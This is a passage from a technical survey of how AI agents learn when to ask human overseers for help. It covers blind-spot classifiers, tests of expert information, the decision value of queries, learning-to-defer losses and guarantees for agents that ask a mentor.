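Feedback on random scenes gives the best results, but people don't normally give feedback that way. They demonstrate a task from start to finish or correct the agent as it attempts the task, and these two kinds of feedback cover different states. A demonstrator moves away from bad fruit early, so the demonstrations contain few scenes near bad fruit. The agent heads for all fruit, so an overseer who corrects it sees the dangerous scenes. This difference mostly disappears with a strict overseer, who interrupts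 at every deviation and keeps the agent on the demonstrator's route.

The researchers then let the agent ask for the best action whenever the classifier gave a warning. These are the results in FlappyBird:

| When the agent asks | Reward, strict | Steps with a query, strict | Reward, lenient | Steps with a query, lenient |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Never | −318.8 | 0% | −316.2 | 0% |
| Warning learned from judged demonstrations | −151.2 | 25% | −373.5 | 5% |
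| Warning learned from demonstrations alone | −197.8 | 20% | −186.5 | 23% |
| Warning learned from corrections | −147.2 | 21% | −125.4 | 14% |
| Always | 12.7 | 100% | 12.7 | 100% |

With a lenient overseer and corrections, the agent asked at 14% of steps and recovered 58% of the reward it loses when it never asks. Without a comparison to an agent that asks equally often at random, it is unclear how much of this gain came from asking at the right moments.

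An agent that learned from judged demonstrations did worse than one that never asked for help. The demonstrator flew low from the start, and the lenient overseer accepted the agent's choice to fly high at that point because it was not yet dangerous. The classifier therefore learned that these early scenes were safe, and the demonstrations contained no examples of the trouble that followed. When the agent instead labeled every difference from the demonstrator's actions as bad, it asked for help early and the overseer steered it away from danger. So a warning system can earn a fairly good reward even if many of its warnings are technically false.

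### Testing whether an expert uses hidden information

Asking the overseer for help is useful only if the overseer has something to add. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine et al., 2023) proposes a way to test whether an expert uses information that an algorithm lacks. Comparing their accuracy can't settle this, because an expert may use valuable extra information and still make more mistakes than the algorithm. The test pairs cases that look identical to the algorithm and, for each pair, flips a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two decisions. It repeats this many times and counts how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones. If the expert uses only what the algorithm sees, the swaps shouldn't matter on average, so a low count suggests that the expert uses other information.

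They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract, whom doctors had admitted or sent home. A standard risk score uses nine facts about each patient, such as pulse and blood pressure. A doctor can also ask whether the patient takes blood-thinning medication, which makes severe bleeding more likely but isn't part of the score.

The doctors' decisions turned out to be right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99% for the doctors. Yet the test showed that the doctors were using information the score didn't include. Among 1,000 pairs of identical-looking patients, swapping the decisions changed the number of errors in only 44. In 42 of these, the doctors had admitted the right patient and sent the right one home, and in 2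 they had done the reverse. If the doctors had no extra information, the split should have been about even.

The test assumes that a decision doesn't affect the outcome. This assumption could be false if patients in hospital are more likely to get urgent treatment, but at these hospitals a different specialist usually decided on urgent treatment, which makes it more plausible.

Finding out which patients benefit from a doctor's opinion is harder. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of these patients by the nine inputs, which gave 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. So even an agent with a coarse view may get too few labels per observation to identify its blind spots one by one.

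Their remedy is to form larger groups that are *algorithmically indistinguishable*. A group S qualifies if no predictor f in a chosen class has more than a weak relation to the outcome Y within the group:

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

Here X is the algorithm's input, α is a small tolerance, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. With small decision trees as the chosen class, the patients fell into seven groups. A hospital can then check whether the doctors' decisions predict outcomes in each group, and ask a doctor only in the groups where they do.

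Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) prove in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* that a linear function of the expert's prediction Ŷ, fitted within such a group, has a squared error at least 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α lower than that of any predictor in the class. If an overseer reports perfectly whether there is an ambulance, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the guaranteed improvement is about 0.03, well below the actual improvement of 0.09.

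They also compared radiologists with eight algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. Neither side was clearly better overall, but all eight algorithms gave a positive result for the same 148 patients (29.6%). One radiologist correctly cleared 43% of the healthy patients in this group but missed 16% of the sick ones.

The radiologists saw only the X-rays, which the algorithms also received, so the algorithms had access to the useful feature but didn't use it. Better training may be enough to fix the problem when an expert adds information within a broad group like this. If the expert can distinguish cases with identical inputs, as the doctors did, better training on the same inputs won't help.

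### The value of an answer

An overseer's answer gives the agent the hidden feature while it acts. If h is the answer, its value at observation o is

E[ maxₐ E[r(s, a) | o, h] | o ] − maxₐ E[r(s, a) | o]

The first term is the average payoff if the agent chooses after hearing the answer, and the second is the payoff if it chooses without the answer. In the ambulance example, a reliable answer raises the average payoff by 0.56, which is everything the car loses to aliasing. The car should ask whenever the penalty for a query is less than 0.56.

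In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) express the same value as the average loss from sticking with the original action after hearing the answer, and prove the equality in the proof-checking language Lean. The car's original action is to slow down, which loses 0.4 on a clear road and 2 with an ambulance, so the value is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.56.

This means that an answer is worth nothing if it never changes the action, however informative it is. Suppose the person answering is sometimes wrong, equally often in both kinds of scene:

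| Answers that are right | Chance of an ambulance after "ambulance" | Chance of an ambulance after "clear" | Value of asking |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.56 |
| 90% | 50% | 1.2% | 0.36 |
| 70% | 21% | 4.5% | 0 |

With 70% accuracy, the answer moves the chance of an ambulance from 10% to either 21% or 4.5%. Slowing down is still best in both cases, so the car gains nothing. The answer becomes useful at about 71% accuracy.

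Shah and colleagues criticise tests of expert information for ignoring this. They combined an X-ray classifier with the judgements of five radiologists on five conditions, which gave 25 pairs of radiologist and condition. When correct positive and negative decisions earned the same reward, asking a radiologist was generally worth more in cases where their judgement improved the prediction more. The correlation averaged 0.48 and was positive in all 25 pairs.

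They then made a correct negative decision worth five times as much as a correct positive one, so treating a patient as ill required a probability above 5/6. The readers' information was the same, but it rarely moved the probability past the new threshold. In 18 of the 25 pairs, asking had no estimated value for any patient. Even among the tenth of cases where reader and model disagreed most, an average of 97.4% of queries were worth nothing. Under this weighting, a hospital that sent its most disputed X-rays to a radiologist would waste most of the radiologist's time.

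### Learning when to defer

To use this value, an agent has to predict from its own observations when the overseer will do better. *Learning to defer* means training a system either to answer or to pass the case to an expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, allow the expert to have information that the system lacks. If all errors count the same, the best rule is to defer when, given what the system sees, the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system's best answer. If each query carries a penalty, the expert's advantage has to be at least as large as the penalty.

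They train the system by treating "ask" as one more possible answer. If q gives the system's probabilities, y is the right answer and x is what the system sees, the loss for one example is

−log q(y | x) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] · log q(ask | x)

The system needs only a record of the expert's answers and never sees the hidden feature. Suppose the car has to say whether there is an ambulance, and the expert is always right. Training then produces probabilities of 0.45 for "no ambulance", 0.05 for "ambulance" and 0.5 for "ask", so the car asks. This version counts only errors, but Mozannar and Sontag's general version accepts any payoffs, so a developer could enter those from the ambulance example.

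Training the two parts together lets the system concentrate on cases that the expert handles badly. In one test with 2,000 training images, the simulated expert recognised five of ten kinds of object perfectly and guessed on the rest. The combined system was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% for a method that estimated the system's and the expert's confidence separately. In another test, an expert that imitated human annotators was right 95.2% of the time on its own. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time and passed about half of the images to the expert.

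These simulated experts had different skills from the system but saw no features hidden from it, so the tests don't show how well the method finds cases where only hidden information helps. Mozannar and Sontag describe identifying such cases as the hard part. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Mozannar and Sontag's loss and several extensions also lack a useful guarantee. Minimising the loss may not find a combination of models that makes no errors, even if the available models include one.

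Deferral can also make a system less fair. In a test on offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the simulated expert. It was 0.449 when the two were combined using the method based on separate confidence estimates.

### Guarantees for agents that ask

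Learning to defer requires many recorded mistakes, which is unacceptable if one mistake can be fatal. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that starts with no knowledge and can ask a mentor what to do. The agent should avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor while asking less and less often.

They prove that this is impossible in general. In the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the safe action in one region doesn't help the agent find it in another, so an agent that rarely asks has to guess in most of them.

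The goal becomes achievable if the mentor follows a rule that is simple enough to learn and if advice carries over between similar situations. The second condition, *local generalisation*, says that

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action a in situation x, m(x) is the mentor's action there, and L is a constant. Using the mentor's advice from x′ in situation x can therefore do little harm if x and x′ are close. The agent mostly follows a policy that it learns from the mentor's answers, but asks for help if the mentor has never advised the policy's proposed action in a similar situation.

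Aliasing breaks this condition if the agent measures similarity by what it observes. A clear road and a road with an ambulance are then at distance zero, so the condition requires advice for one to be perfectly safe in the other. The car would ask for help the first time it got this observation and would probably be told "keep driving". After that it would treat the scene as familiar and keep driving in front of ambulances, except when it made an occasional random query, and these become rarer over time.

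*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to long tasks in which the agent must also earn a high reward. It lists full observability among its limiting assumptions. Its bound on the share of steps with a query can also shrink very slowly. If the agent describes situations with n numbers, the bound shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. Ignoring constants, after a million steps this factor is about 3% for n = 1 but 53% for n = 10.

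These guarantees protect an agent from situations that look new to it. But blind spots often look familiar to the agent, so a detector for unusual observations cannot replace labels from someone who sees more than the agent does.

### Costs, delays and blind spots without clues

An agent can use visible clues to decide when to ask for help. If the car can see whether the traffic ahead moves aside, a reliable answer is worth 0.36 when it does and 0.25 when it doesn't. With a penalty of 0.3 per query, the car should ask only when the traffic moves aside, which happens in 12.5% of scenes. It would still drive on in front of one ambulance in five, because the traffic doesn't move aside for those.

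The number of available people also limits how often agents can ask. After learning from corrections, the FlappyBird agent asked for help 14% of the time. If Waymo's 3,000 cars needed a person that often, the company would need 420 remote staff on duty at any one time instead of about 70.

The overseer in FlappyBird answered immediately, but a person needs time to understand a scene. If only half of the answers arrive in time and the car slows down when one doesn't, asking is worth 0.28 instead of 0.56. The agent also needs something safe to do while it waits. A car on a quiet street may be able to slow down safely, but a bird between two pipes has no safe way to wait.

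Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that blind spots correlate with something the agent sees. This holds in their games, where bad fruit falls only on the right-hand side. If ambulances were equally likely in every scene the car could distinguish, its classifier could learn only that the overall risk is 10%, so it would have to flag every scene or none. If the car could ask for help in only one scene out of ten, it could do no better than choose those scenes at random, for a gain of 0.056 per scene.

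A hidden feature that never appeared during feedback is even harder to handle, because the agent has no bad label to learn from and so no reason to ask for help. The overseer then has to watch every scene to notice the danger and step in unprompted.
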